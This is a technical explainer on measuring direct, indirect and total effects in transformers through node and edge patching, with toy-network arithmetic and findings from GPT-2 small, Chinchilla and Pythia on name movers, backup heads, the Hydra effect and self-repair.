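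The total effect is the change in the output from editing the sentence itself, such as replacing "nurse" with "man". Node patching keeps the original sentence and sets only the neuron to the value it would have for "man", which gives the natural indirect effect. The natural direct effect is the change from replacing the word with "man" while holding the neuron at its value for "nurse". It covers all influence that reaches the output without passing through that neuron, including that of every other neuron and head.

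Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also say that replacing a node's value measures the natural indirect effect through it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extend the term to edges in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods of finding circuits. They define a component's indirect effect as the change in the score when its activation is replaced with its activation on another input, and they say that patching edges one at a time computes each edge's exact indirect effect. In this usage, even the edge from a module to the final output has an indirect effect, because it is one of the routes from the input to the output.

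The last column of the table gives the numbers for module B.

| Intervention | Module's value as the cause | Network's input as the cause | Module B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the node | Total effect of the module | Indirect effect through the module | 2 |
| Patch the edge to the output | Direct effect of the module | Indirect effect through that edge | 4 |
| Patch all the other outgoing edges | Indirect effect of the module | Indirect effect through those edges | −2 |
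| Patch the edge to one receiver in the middle | Path-specific effect | Indirect effect through that edge | −2 |
| Corrupt the input but hold the module at its clean value | – | Direct effect, bypassing the module | 1 |
| Corrupt the input | – | Total effect of the input | 3 |

The third and fourth rows agree because C is B's only receiver apart from the output. In the fifth row, A writes 0, B keeps its clean 4, and C reads 4 and writes −2, so the output is 2.

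The total effect of B and the indirect effect through B are the same number from the same experiment. The two direct effects are different quantities, since 4 is what B itself adds to the output and 1 is the part of the input's effect that doesn't pass through B.

Replacing a head's output with zeros or an average changes the head's value, and that change has a total effect. But there may be no sentence on which the head would produce that value, so the result isn't strictly an indirect effect of any change to the input. Treating the module's value as the cause is more useful for comparing node patches with edge patches, because if the input is treated as the cause, the effects measured by both are indirect.

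### Which modules count as nodes

An effect is direct only relative to a given set of variables it might have passed through. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects for Groups*, a paper on causal inference, says that researchers have to specify those variables before "direct" and "indirect" mean anything. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues make the related point that we can draw a network's computation as many different graphs by merging or splitting nodes.

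Wang and colleagues count only attention heads as nodes. In their terms, a head affects a receiver directly if its influence doesn't pass through another head, even if it passes through several MLPs. They measure this in four forward passes:

1. Run the network on the corrupted sentence and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the clean sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the clean sentence again with the sender's corrupted output, and hold every other head at its clean output. Let the MLPs and the layer normalisations recompute. Save the query, key or value that the receiver would now compute, or the end of the residual stream if the receiver is the final output.
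4. Run it on the clean sentence once more, give the receiver the saved vector, and let everything after the receiver recompute. Compare the logit difference with the clean one.

The result is averaged over more than 200 sentence pairs. The third pass holds the other heads' outputs at their clean values, which blocks every route through those heads. It recomputes the MLPs, so the saved vector includes any effect of the change that passes through them.

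In the three-module network, suppose that A and C are heads and B is an MLP. To measure A's direct effect on the output in this way, we hold C at −3, set A to 0 and let B recompute, so B also writes 0. The final sum is $0 + 0 - 3 = -3$, and the effect is 6. A's direct effect was 2 when B was a node of its own. The total effect is 3 in both cases, because a node patch on A lets both B and C recompute. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, so it changes from 1 to −3.

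The same happens when the receiver is in the middle. Patching the edge A→C had an effect of −1. In the four-pass procedure, B's response also reaches C, so C reads 0 and writes 0. The output rises to 6, and the effect is −3.

A single "direct" connection can therefore contain many paths. Three MLPs lie between a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small and the logits, and the influence can pass through any combination of them or none, which makes eight paths. A head in the first layer has 12 MLPs after it, which makes 4,096 paths. The MLPs also matter for the task. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do it well with any one MLP after the first removed, but couldn't do it at all with all of those later MLPs removed.

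Every MLP is instead a node in the graphs used by Lieberum and colleagues, McGrath and colleagues, and the edge-patching programs described earlier, so a head's influence through an MLP is indirect. A head's direct effect on the logits in the indirect object study is therefore a different quantity from the effect of its edge to the output in these graphs.

Wang and colleagues' version suits a study of how heads pass information to each other. But a large direct effect in that version doesn't show that the head itself writes the answer into the residual stream, since a later MLP may do so in response to the head. Counting MLPs as nodes separates these two cases, though the graph then has more edges to test and explain. Splitting a layer into heads, or an MLP into neurons, doesn't create this ambiguity about direct effects, because the parts run in parallel and none stands between another part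 and the output.

The four-pass procedure also differs from edge patching when there is more than one receiver. Suppose all three modules are heads and we patch A's connections to B and C together. In the third pass, C's saved input contains A's corrupted 0 and B's clean 4. In the fourth, B reads 0 and writes 0, but C still reads the saved 4 and writes −2, as if B hadn't changed. The output is $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$, and the effect is 3. Edge patching lets C read B's new output, which gives A's indirect effect of 1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their path patching ignores interactions between heads in the same group of receivers. In one experiment where those interactions mattered, they went back to node patching.

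### Direct logit attribution

We can estimate a module's direct effect without patching anything. After the last normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the stream, so we can take a module's output from the clean run and work out how much it adds to the logit difference:

$$\text{DLA} = \frac{\text{out} \cdot d}{\sigma}, \qquad d = W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]$$

$W_U[\text{Mary}]$ is the part of the unembedding matrix that produces the logit for "Mary", so $d$ is the direction in the stream that raises the "Mary" logit relative to the "John" logit. In the clean run, the last normalisation divides the stream by $\sigma$. We can fold the normalisation's learned weights into the unembedding matrix, and if the normalisation subtracts the mean, we subtract each output's mean from that output.

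This method is called direct logit attribution. Lieberum and colleagues call it logit attribution, and McGrath and colleagues describe it as measuring importance by unembedding. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) applies it to transformers that predict the next vector in a sequence, and projects onto the correct vector instead of a difference between two words.

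One clean run gives the score of every module. Lieberum and colleagues used the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as it answered multiple-choice questions. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP, which makes 5,200 modules. An exact test of each module's edge to the output would have required changing the final sum 5,200 times for each prompt.

A question with four possible answers has no single wrong answer to subtract, so Lieberum and colleagues subtract the average contribution to the letters A, B, C and D from the contribution to the right letter. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average over the whole vocabulary, so a module also scores higher if it raises all four letters above other words. This helps the model answer with a letter but doesn't help it choose the right one.

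Direct logit attribution doesn't use a corrupted run, whereas a direct effect compares two values. If we keep $\sigma$ fixed, the direct effect is

$$\frac{(\text{out}^{\text{clean}} - \text{out}^{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot d}{\sigma}$$

The direct effect equals the attribution score only if the corrupted output adds nothing to the logit difference, as when the replacement value is zero. A, B and C all write 0 in the corrupted run, so their direct effects equal their clean outputs of 2, 4 and −3. For replacement values taken from other prompts, McGrath and colleagues expect the corrupted output's contribution to be negligible if the prompts are well chosen, since a good replacement shouldn't still promote the original answer.

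The choice of corrupted sentence can make that term large. Suppose a head adds 2 to the difference between "Mary" and "John" by copying the right name. If the corrupted sentence uses three unrelated names, the head's corrupted output should add about 0 on average, so both methods give about 2. But if the corrupted sentence keeps the two names and has Mary give the drink, the right answer becomes "John", and the head's corrupted output may add −2. The direct effect is then 4, while the attribution score is still 2. A head that favours "Mary" by 2 in every sentence has an attribution score of 2 but a direct effect of 0.

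Attribution scores also apply to the graph in which MLPs are nodes. The projection excludes a head's effect through later MLPs, so it can differ greatly from the direct effect in the four-pass procedure, even when the replacement value is zero.

The last difference is the scale $\sigma$, which changes in an actual patch of the edge to the output. Suppose a module adds nothing in the direction $d$, but its output is large enough that replacing it makes the scale 10% smaller. The other terms in the sum are then divided by a smaller scale, so (ignoring the normalisation's learned shift) a logit difference of 3.56 becomes $3.56 / 0.9 \approx 3.96$. The patch therefore gives the module a direct effect of about −0.4, while attribution with a fixed scale gives it 0.

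Both answers fit Pearl's definition, but they differ in where they place the scale. If the scale is part of how the output is computed, the rescaling belongs to the module's direct effect. If the scale is a variable between the module and the output, we hold it at its clean value, and the rescaling belongs to the indirect effect. An advantage of fixing the scale is that the contributions of all the modules still add up to the logits.

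The scores must be scaled to be in units of logits. Wang and colleagues projected head outputs onto the names without scaling them, and note that their results are therefore not scaled correctly. They tried to approximate the normalisation, but found this complicated and got similar correlations. Normalising each head's output by its own spread would be worse, because a head that writes a tiny vector would look as influential as one that writes a large vector.

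In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues found that patching any one component changed the final scale very little, because the last few layers contribute most of it. They warn that the approximation may fail for components in those layers, for instance if a researcher replaces one with zeros.

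## Do the effects of a module's edges add up to the effect of the module?

The effects of a module's edges add up exactly to the effect of the module in a linear network, but usually not in a transformer. Patching all of a module's outgoing edges together always has the same effect as patching its node, so any difference between the summed edge effects and the node's effect must come from patching the edges one at a time.

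### Linear networks

In the three-module network, A's edges had effects of 2, 2 and −1, and node A had an effect of 3. Every path from A to the output leaves A through exactly one edge, and in a linear network each path multiplies A's value by a fixed number:

- Through A→output, the output receives $1 \times a$.
- Through A→B, B doubles $a$, and C takes away half of the result, so the output receives $2 \times (1 - 0.5) \times a = 1 \times a$.
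- Through A→C, the output receives $-0.5 \times a$.

Corrupting A lowers $a$ by 2, which gives 2, 2 and −1. The multipliers don't depend on what the other edges carry, so each edge has the same effect whether we patch it alone or with the rest.

Even so, a node can have an effect of 0 when its edges do not. Suppose C subtracts its inputs, so that $c = -(a + b)$. The output is now 0 on every input, and nodes A and B both have an effect of 0. But A→output has an effect of 2 and A→C an effect of −2, while B's two edges have effects of 4 and −4. A researcher who patched only nodes would find C, with an effect of −6, and conclude that A and B do nothing.

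### A module that acts only when the others fall short

Now let C write

$$c = \max(0,\; 5 - (a + b))$$

If A and B together write less than 5, C writes the difference. Otherwise, it writes nothing. This is a small example of self-repair, in which later modules offset the loss of an earlier one. On the clean input, $a + b = 6$, so $c = 0$ and $y = 6$. On the corrupted input, $a = b = 0$, so $c = 5$ and $y = 5$.

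The table gives the effect of corrupting each part of A's output in the clean run, and the gain in $y$ from restoring it in the corrupted run.

| Where A's value changes | $y$ after corrupting | Effect | $y$ after restoring | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→output | 0 + 4 + 0 = 4 | 2 | 2 + 0 + 5 = 7 | 2 |
| A→B | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 1 | 0 + 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 |
| A→C | 2 + 4 + 1 = 7 | −1 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | −2 |
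| Sum of the edges | – | 2 | – | 0 |
| Node A | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 | 1 | 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 | 1 |

The edges add up to 2 in one direction and 0 in the other, and the node scores 1 in both.

The gap comes from C, which writes 0 unless its input falls below 5. Its clean input is 6, so the first unit of any drop has no effect. Corrupting A→B lowers the input by 4, and C writes 3. Corrupting A→C lowers it by 2, and C writes 1. Corrupting both edges lowers it by 6, and C writes 5 instead of 3 + 1, because the unit with no effect is subtracted once rather than twice. In the restoring direction, C's output starts at 5 and can't go below 0. Restoring A→B alone lowers the output by 4 and restoring A→C alone lowers it by 2, but restoring both lowers it by only 5.

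The difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is an interaction. Writing $E$ for the effect of corrupting a set of edges,

$$I = E(\text{A→B and A→C}) - E(\text{A→B}) - E(\text{A→C}) = -1 - 1 + 1 = -1$$

The edge effects plus the interaction give the node effect: $2 + 1 - 1 - 1 = 1$.

Statisticians meet the same problem in medical data. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* (Gao, Li and Luo, 2022) studies how alcohol affects blood pressure through body mass index and a liver enzyme, where body mass index also affects the enzyme. This is the same graph as ours, with alcohol as A, body mass index as B and the enzyme as C. The paper's term for the interaction between the two mediators is −1 on our network, and the paper reports it separately instead of dividing it among the routes. This is accurate, but the number of interaction terms grows quickly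 with the number of edges. A head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small has 76 outgoing edges, which make 2,850 pairs, not counting larger groups.

The effects of whole paths don't add up to the effect of A either. Four paths lead from A to the output, and patching each alone gives 2 for the direct path, 4 through B, −1 through C, and −3 through B and then C. These sum to 2 again, which differs from the effect of A because patching A sends C two changes at once, while patching a single path sends it at most one.

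### Direct and indirect effects still add up, until the last normalisation

A's direct effect here is 2. Corrupting A→B and A→C together changes the output to $2 + 0 + 5 = 7$, so A's indirect effect is −1. The two effects add up to the node's effect of 1 even though the network is nonlinear.

This works because the output is a sum, so A's term can't interact with the others. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) gives the general condition. The sum of the direct and indirect effects, measured from the same baseline, differs from the total effect by a "mediated interaction", which is zero unless the cause changes the mediator and the two interact in their effect on the outcome.

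A final layer normalisation creates that interaction. In a simplified version, suppose the stream ends as a vector with two entries, $a + b + c$ and a constant 8. The network divides the vector by its length and outputs the first entry.

- Clean run: (6, 8) has length 10, so the output is 0.600.
- A→output corrupted: (4, 8) gives 0.447, a direct effect of 0.153.
- A→B and A→C corrupted: (7, 8) gives 0.659, an indirect effect of −0.059.
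- Node A corrupted: (5, 8) gives 0.530, a total effect of 0.070.

A's direct and indirect effects add up to 0.094, about a third more than its total effect. The network divides all contributions by a length that depends partly on A's, so removing A's contribution also changes how much C's compensating increase affects the output. In Chinchilla, patching one component barely changed this length, so the gap should be small for most modules.

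The direct and indirect effects add up to the module's effect if we measure the indirect effect after corrupting the direct edge. Going from (4, 8) to (5, 8) has an effect of −0.083, and $0.153 - 0.083 = 0.070$.

### Patching the edges one after another

The same method works for any number of edges. We patch them one at a time, leave each one corrupted, and credit each edge with the further change at its step. The credits must sum to the node's effect, because the sequence starts at the clean run and ends with every outgoing edge corrupted.

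However, the edges' effects depend on the order of patching. In the network with the new C, A→output has an effect of 2 wherever it comes in the order. If A→B comes before A→C, A→B has an effect of 1 and A→C has an effect of −2. If A→C comes first, its effect is −1 and the effect of A→B is 0. The effects add up to 1 in both orders, but A→B has a nonzero effect only when it comes before A→C.

Averaging over all the orders removes the arbitrary choice. The result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players:

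$$\phi_e = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[E(\text{edges before } e, \text{ plus } e) - E(\text{edges before } e)\big]$$

With three edges there are six orders, and the averages are 2 for A→output, 0.5 for A→B and −1.5 for A→C.

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) applied this idea to the edges of a causal graph. Its graphs connect the input features of a prediction model, such as age and blood pressure, but the same arithmetic applies to our network. A node's credit is the sum of the credits on its outgoing edges, and the credit flowing into any intermediate node equals the credit flowing out. In our network, A→C gets −1.5 and B→C gets −3.5, which add up to the −5 on C→output. Patching one edge at a time instead gives −1 for A→C, −3 for B→C and −5 for C→output. In a linear model every order gives the same credits, so one order is enough.

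Daniel and colleagues started differently but reached much the same average. With two mediators in sequence there are four paths, and each path's effect has eight versions, depending on whether each of the other three paths carries the old value or the new one. Choosing one version for each path gives 4,096 possible sums, of which only 24 always equal the total effect. There are also 24 ways to order four paths, and the weights that Daniel and colleagues use to average the decompositions are the Shapley weights for four players.

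They know of no intuitive interpretation of the averaged effects when there are two or more mediators. I think this is the method's main drawback. "The output falls by 1 if only this edge is corrupted" describes an experiment you can run, but an average of 0.5 for A→B doesn't match any single run, because the edge contributes 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the rest.

There is also more than one way to average over a graph. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also treat edges as players, but they object that Shapley Flow gives intermediate variables no credit for anything they don't inherit from their parents. This matters for a variable like a patient's blood pressure, which has causes outside the graph, but less in a neural network, where the input and the fixed weights determine every module's output. Each paper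 claims that its method is the only one that satisfies its axioms, but the two papers use different axioms.

Computing the values exactly also takes exponentially many evaluations, as Sun and colleagues note. The head with 76 outgoing edges has about $7.6 \times 10^{22}$ subsets of edges. Researchers sample orders of the edges instead. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg sampled 10,000 orders, which for this head would take about 750,000 forward passes per pair of sentences.

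Single-edge effects are still useful without any of this, provided nobody reads them as shares. As percentages of node A's effect, its three edges come to 200%, 100% and −100%. Daniel and colleagues criticise an earlier study for a related step: it divided each path's effect by the sum of the path effects, which in general isn't the total effect. (Gradient-based attribution scores do add up from edges to nodes, because they treat the network as linear around the clean run.)

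### When node and edge scores disagree

Suppose that A's output travels along two edges, whose routes meet again at a later module D, and that only D writes to the output. Each route delivers 2 to D in the clean run and 0 once its edge is corrupted. Call the two deliveries $u$ and $v$. Node and edge scores can then disagree under four conditions:

- Opposite signs: D writes $u - v$. The edges have effects of 2 and −2, and the node has an effect of 0. The sum is correct, but the node score hides both edges.
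- Saturation: D writes $u + v$ up to a maximum of 3. Corrupting one edge lowers D from 3 to 2, so the edges sum to 2, while the node has an effect of 3.
- Redundancy (either route suffices): D writes the larger of $u$ and $v$. Each edge has an effect of 0, and the node has an effect of 2.
- Joint need (both routes are required): D writes the smaller of $u$ and $v$. Each edge has an effect of 2, so the edges sum to 4, while the node has an effect of 2.

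In the restoring direction, the edges sum to 4 under saturation, 4 under redundancy and 0 under joint need. Running both directions therefore helps distinguish redundancy from joint need. Shapley values can't distinguish them, because each edge's value is 1 in both cases.

The C that tops up the sum is an example of saturation, because it is at its minimum in the clean run. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe a version with more routes, in which a module takes a majority vote among identical inputs. If A fed five such inputs, corrupting one or two of the edges from A to them would not change the result, but corrupting a third would flip it. They consider it more realistic for several correlated signals to feed a function that levels off, such as a sigmoid.

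Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in a trained model, GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. They labelled each edge into a receiver as part of an AND gate if only the corrupting search found it, part of an OR gate if only the restoring search found it, and part of an "ADDER" gate if both did. They then removed one or two edges of the same type from a receiver and measured the change in the output distribution, repeating this 30 times for each receiver.

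Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. The OR result partly follows from the sorting, which had already picked out edges that corrupting did not detect. The AND result is more informative, because nothing in the sorting guarantees that the second removal adds so little. In the examples shown, the edges in OR gates mostly come from heads with the same function, and the edges in AND gates come from heads with different functions.

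These gates join edges from different senders, while the sums above are over the edges out of one sender. Gates can still affect those sums, because edges out of one module interact only where their routes meet again, and a gate is one such place.

Redundancy also makes the result of an edge-by-edge search such as ACDC depend on the order in which it tests edges. At an OR gate with two inputs, ACDC removes the first edge it tests because that edge seems useless, and the second then becomes essential. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. ACDC circuits of 1,000 edges disagreed on about 22 more edges when the search only corrupted than when it combined both patching directions.

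### Patching two nodes together and subtracting

Some researchers try to measure a connection using node patches alone. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, start from the corrupted run and restore nodes to their clean values. If $E_u$ is the gain from restoring $u$ and $E_{u,v}$ the gain from restoring both, they define the "direct influence" of $u$ on $v$ as

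$$w(u \to v) = E_{u,v} - E_u$$

They read a large positive value as a sign that $v$ mediates part of $u$'s effect, but the original linear network shows why this reading fails. Restoring A brings back the whole clean run, including B's clean value, so $E_A = 3$. Restoring B as well adds nothing, so $w(\text{A} \to \text{B}) = 0$, even though B receives its entire input from A and the edge A→B has an effect of 2. Conversely, $w$ can be positive for two modules with no connection between them. If each adds 2 to the final sum, then $w = 4 - 2 = 2$.

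The difference measures how much $v$'s clean value adds when $u$ is already clean. That addition comes mostly from information $v$ got from somewhere other than $u$, so the difference measures nearly the opposite of mediation.

An appendix to the same paper also uses the term mediation for a different formula, $E_{u,v} - E_v$. This formula holds $v$ at its clean value in both terms, so it measures the part of $u$'s effect that does not pass through $v$. For A and B it gives $3 - 2 = 1$, the sum of the effects of A→output and A→C. Subtracting this from $E_A$ leaves the part that passes through B, which is 2, the same as the effect of the edge A→B. For A and C, the same calculation gives $3 - (3 - (-3)) = -3$, but the edge A→C has an effect of −1. The results differ because holding C fixed blocks every route into C, including the one through B, whereas edge patching changes only the direct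 connection.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tried the second formula on GPT-2 small, with the whole residual stream at one layer and token as a node. They ranked pairs of nodes by how closely the two nodes' patching effects rose and fell together across prompts. The formula averaged 0.018 for the 50 top-ranked pairs and 0.112 for 50 low-ranked ones, but the standard deviation of the low-ranked group was 0.454, so the comparison is largely inconclusive. Patching $u$ changed the activation at $v$ more in the top-ranked pairs (0.373 against 0.102). This is better evidence of influence, but the change includes effects along every route from $u$ to $v$. The method also saves no time, since 120 nodes require 7,140 paired patches per prompt.

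Even all three node measurements together don't determine how the modules are connected. In the linear network, $E_A + E_B - E_{A,B} = 3 + 2 - 3 = 2$, because B passes on what A wrote. The result is also $2 + 2 - 2 = 2$ for two unconnected modules that each supply the same 2 to a receiver that needs only one of them. Heimersheim and Nanda describe another pair of structures that single-node patches can't tell apart. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching the edge A→output distinguishes them because it has an effect only in the second.

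## When do direct and total effects disagree in real language models?

Direct and total effects often disagree. Some heads have a large total effect but almost no direct effect because they work by changing what later heads do. The reverse happens when later modules compensate for a head's removal, so that its total effect is small despite a large direct effect. This second pattern causes more trouble, since a researcher who patches only nodes may conclude that a head hardly matters even though it contributes much of the answer directly.

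### Heads that work through other heads

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object, working backwards from the logits. They label each attention head by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's connection to the logits at the last token, "to". Only a few heads in the final layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, so these heads directly favour "Mary". On average they give "Mary" 59% of their attention, and they seem to copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name early in the network, calculated what each head would write if it attended only to that name, and converted the result to logits. For these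 three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

A name mover could copy "John" as easily as "Mary", so something has to direct its attention to "Mary". Wang and colleagues therefore patched the connections from earlier heads to the name movers' queries, and heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had the largest effects. With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named these four "S-inhibition heads" because they normally keep the name movers' attention away from the subject of the last clause.

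The S-inhibition heads mostly attend to the second "John", so they depend on what earlier heads have written there. Patching the connections to their values revealed four more heads. Two, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. The other two, the induction heads, attend to the word after the first "John" ("went" in the example). Induction heads usually continue a repeated pattern, so if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, they promote B.

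| Heads | Token where they write | Route by which they act |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | "to" | Directly on the logits |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | "to" | Queries of the name movers |
| Duplicate token heads (two) | Second "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads (two) | Second "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Previous token heads (two) | "went" | Keys of the induction heads |

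The name movers are the only heads in the table with a large direct effect. The heads in the last three rows have no direct effect because they write at other token positions.

Node patching alone would have produced a single list of heads that lower the logit difference when corrupted. Patching each token position separately would also have shown roughly where the information is, at the second "John" in earlier layers and at "to" in later ones. But node patching wouldn't have shown that head 9.9 copies the answer while head 8.6 influences which name 9.9 copies, since corrupting either head can lower the logit difference. It also wouldn't have shown whether 8.6 acts through queries, keys or values.

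An S-inhibition head's total effect may also differ from its effect through the name movers' queries. Two other late heads attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, and a node patch on head 8.6 can corrupt their queries too. If they then attend less to "Mary", they lower its logit less, which would offset some of the damage.

Once Wang and colleagues knew the routes, they used node patching to find out what information the routes carry. They replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with values from altered sentences. Alterations that changed the signal about the first "John"'s position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Alterations that changed the name but kept the position lowered it by less than 8% as much. These heads therefore mostly pass on the repeated name's position and very little about which name it is.

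### Direct and total effects in Chinchilla

A year later, Lieberum and colleagues compared the two effects in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using questions from six topics of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They calculated direct effects by logit attribution and averaged them over 128 prompts. Of the model's 5,200 modules, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect.

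They then patched each of the 45 nodes, replacing its output with the one it produced on a question with a different correct letter. They measured the total effect as how far the logits moved towards that letter. The total effects were only loosely correlated with the direct effects.

Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a large total effect. It attends from the final token to the text of the correct answer. To see where its output goes, Lieberum and colleagues patched edges into what they call correct letter heads, which attend to the letter of the correct answer and copy it. Head 18 had the clearest and most consistent effect on where those heads attend. It acts much like an S-inhibition head in GPT-2 small.

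The two modules with the largest direct effects had much lower total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation. They suggested that later modules may weaken logits that are too strong. The gap could also be a side effect of mixing activations from two prompts, or a distortion from fixing the normalisation scale when calculating direct effects.

Because they chose the 45 modules by direct effect, this comparison would miss any module with a large total effect and no direct effect, such as a duplicate token head. They also considered dropping modules with a low total effect, since later modules might cancel their output, but decided against it because the total effects were so erratic. One head had a median total effect of zero but a substantial effect on some prompts. When the correct answer was B, nearly all of the 45 had a negative total effect, and nobody knows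 why. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's performance, so the set as a whole matters even though the single-node scores are hard to interpret.

Lieberum and colleagues suspected that backup behaviour was distorting the single-node patches.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered backup behaviour by accident. To check that they hadn't missed any copies of the name movers, they knocked out all three at once, replacing their outputs with averages over the three-name sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which would take it from 3.56 to about 3.4.

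The researchers repeated the search for direct effects with the name movers still knocked out. Several heads that had mattered little in the first search now had a large effect on the logits. The researchers called the eight strongest backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of these already behave much like name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause.

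A name mover's direct effect excludes the backups' response, because path patching prevents that response, whereas a knockout allows it. Both results are correct, because the name movers write much of the answer in the intact model, but the model can do almost as well without them.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. A model trained this way has to keep working when some of its parts are switched off.

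### Heads that push towards the wrong name

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name they attend to. Their direct effects are negative, and Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers. In the copying test with the sign reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads make the model less confident and so reduce the penalty in training when its prediction is wrong.

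A module that opposes the answer can also partly offset the loss of a module that supports it. In the three-module network, B has a direct effect of 4 but a total effect of 2. The effects differ because C subtracts half of what it reads, so it subtracts less when B's output falls to 0, and not because another module takes over B's function.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a finding by McDougall and colleagues that a head in GPT-2 small suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. Removing the heads that promote a token also weakens this suppression. This "copy suppression" partly explains the backup behaviour on the indirect object task, according to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

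### The Hydra effect

In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a larger model and named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost. They tested a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements. One prompt is about which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally, and the correct completion is "baseball".

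Their modules are whole attention layers and whole MLPs rather than single heads. They measured both effects on the logit of the model's top prediction at the last token, using logit attribution for direct effects and node patching for total effects. For the node patches, they took replacement values from 15 other prompts to average out noise.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer had a larger direct effect than total effect. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away what it writes to the logits and may also break later layers that use its output. The two measures correlated only weakly except in the late layers, where few modules remain to respond to the removal. In the early layers, by contrast, total effects were large and direct effects were almost zero.

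To locate the compensation, McGrath and colleagues recorded the direct effect (DE) of every later layer before and after each removal, and added up the changes:

$$\text{compensation} = \sum_{\text{later layers } l} \left(\text{DE}_l^{\text{after removal}} - \text{DE}_l^{\text{before}}\right)$$

In the three-module network, corrupting B changes C's contribution from −3 to −1. The compensation is 2, or half of B's direct effect.

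In the middle layers of the model, compensation restored about 70% of the loss, so a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit has a total effect of only about 0.3. Compensation was also quite predictable from the direct effect, with a linear relation between the two explaining 92% of the variance at layer 23.

The compensation came from later attention layers and late MLPs. In the examples shown, a later attention layer increased its contribution. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLPs often lower the logit of the top prediction, and like C in the three-module network, they lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted it was removed. Attention layers accounted for more of the response when an early layer was removed, and by layer 23 almost all of the response came from MLPs.

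This model shows compensation even though its developers trained it without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for compensation, although it may have contributed in GPT-2 small.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) removed single heads instead of a whole layer, and tested them on general text instead of only factual prompts. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B, an open model, and a million tokens of its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the logit of the correct next token.

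Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is removed, minus the change in the head's direct effect. With effects measured as clean minus patched, this is the direct effect minus the total effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

Each head has a sizeable direct effect on only a small share of tokens, so results were averaged over the top 2% of tokens for each head. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed head, across several model families and sizes. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the removed head's direct effect, so removing a head that had been promoting the correct token improved the prediction. One head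 in Pythia-410M had substantial direct effects, but they had no clear correlation with the change in the logit when the head was removed.

Part of the self-repair came from the final layer normalisation, with no other module involved. In the Pythia models, the heads and the MLP in a layer run in parallel, so no module comes after the last layer's heads. Even those heads showed self-repair. If $S$ is the final scale before a head's removal and $S'$ the scale after it, removing a head in the last layer changes the correct logit by

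$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

The first term is positive when the removal makes the scale smaller. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a correct logit of 15, and removing it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.3$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no later module has changed its output. With a ratio of 1.04, the logit would rise by 0.08.

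The scale usually falls because a head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when many modules promote the same token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair.

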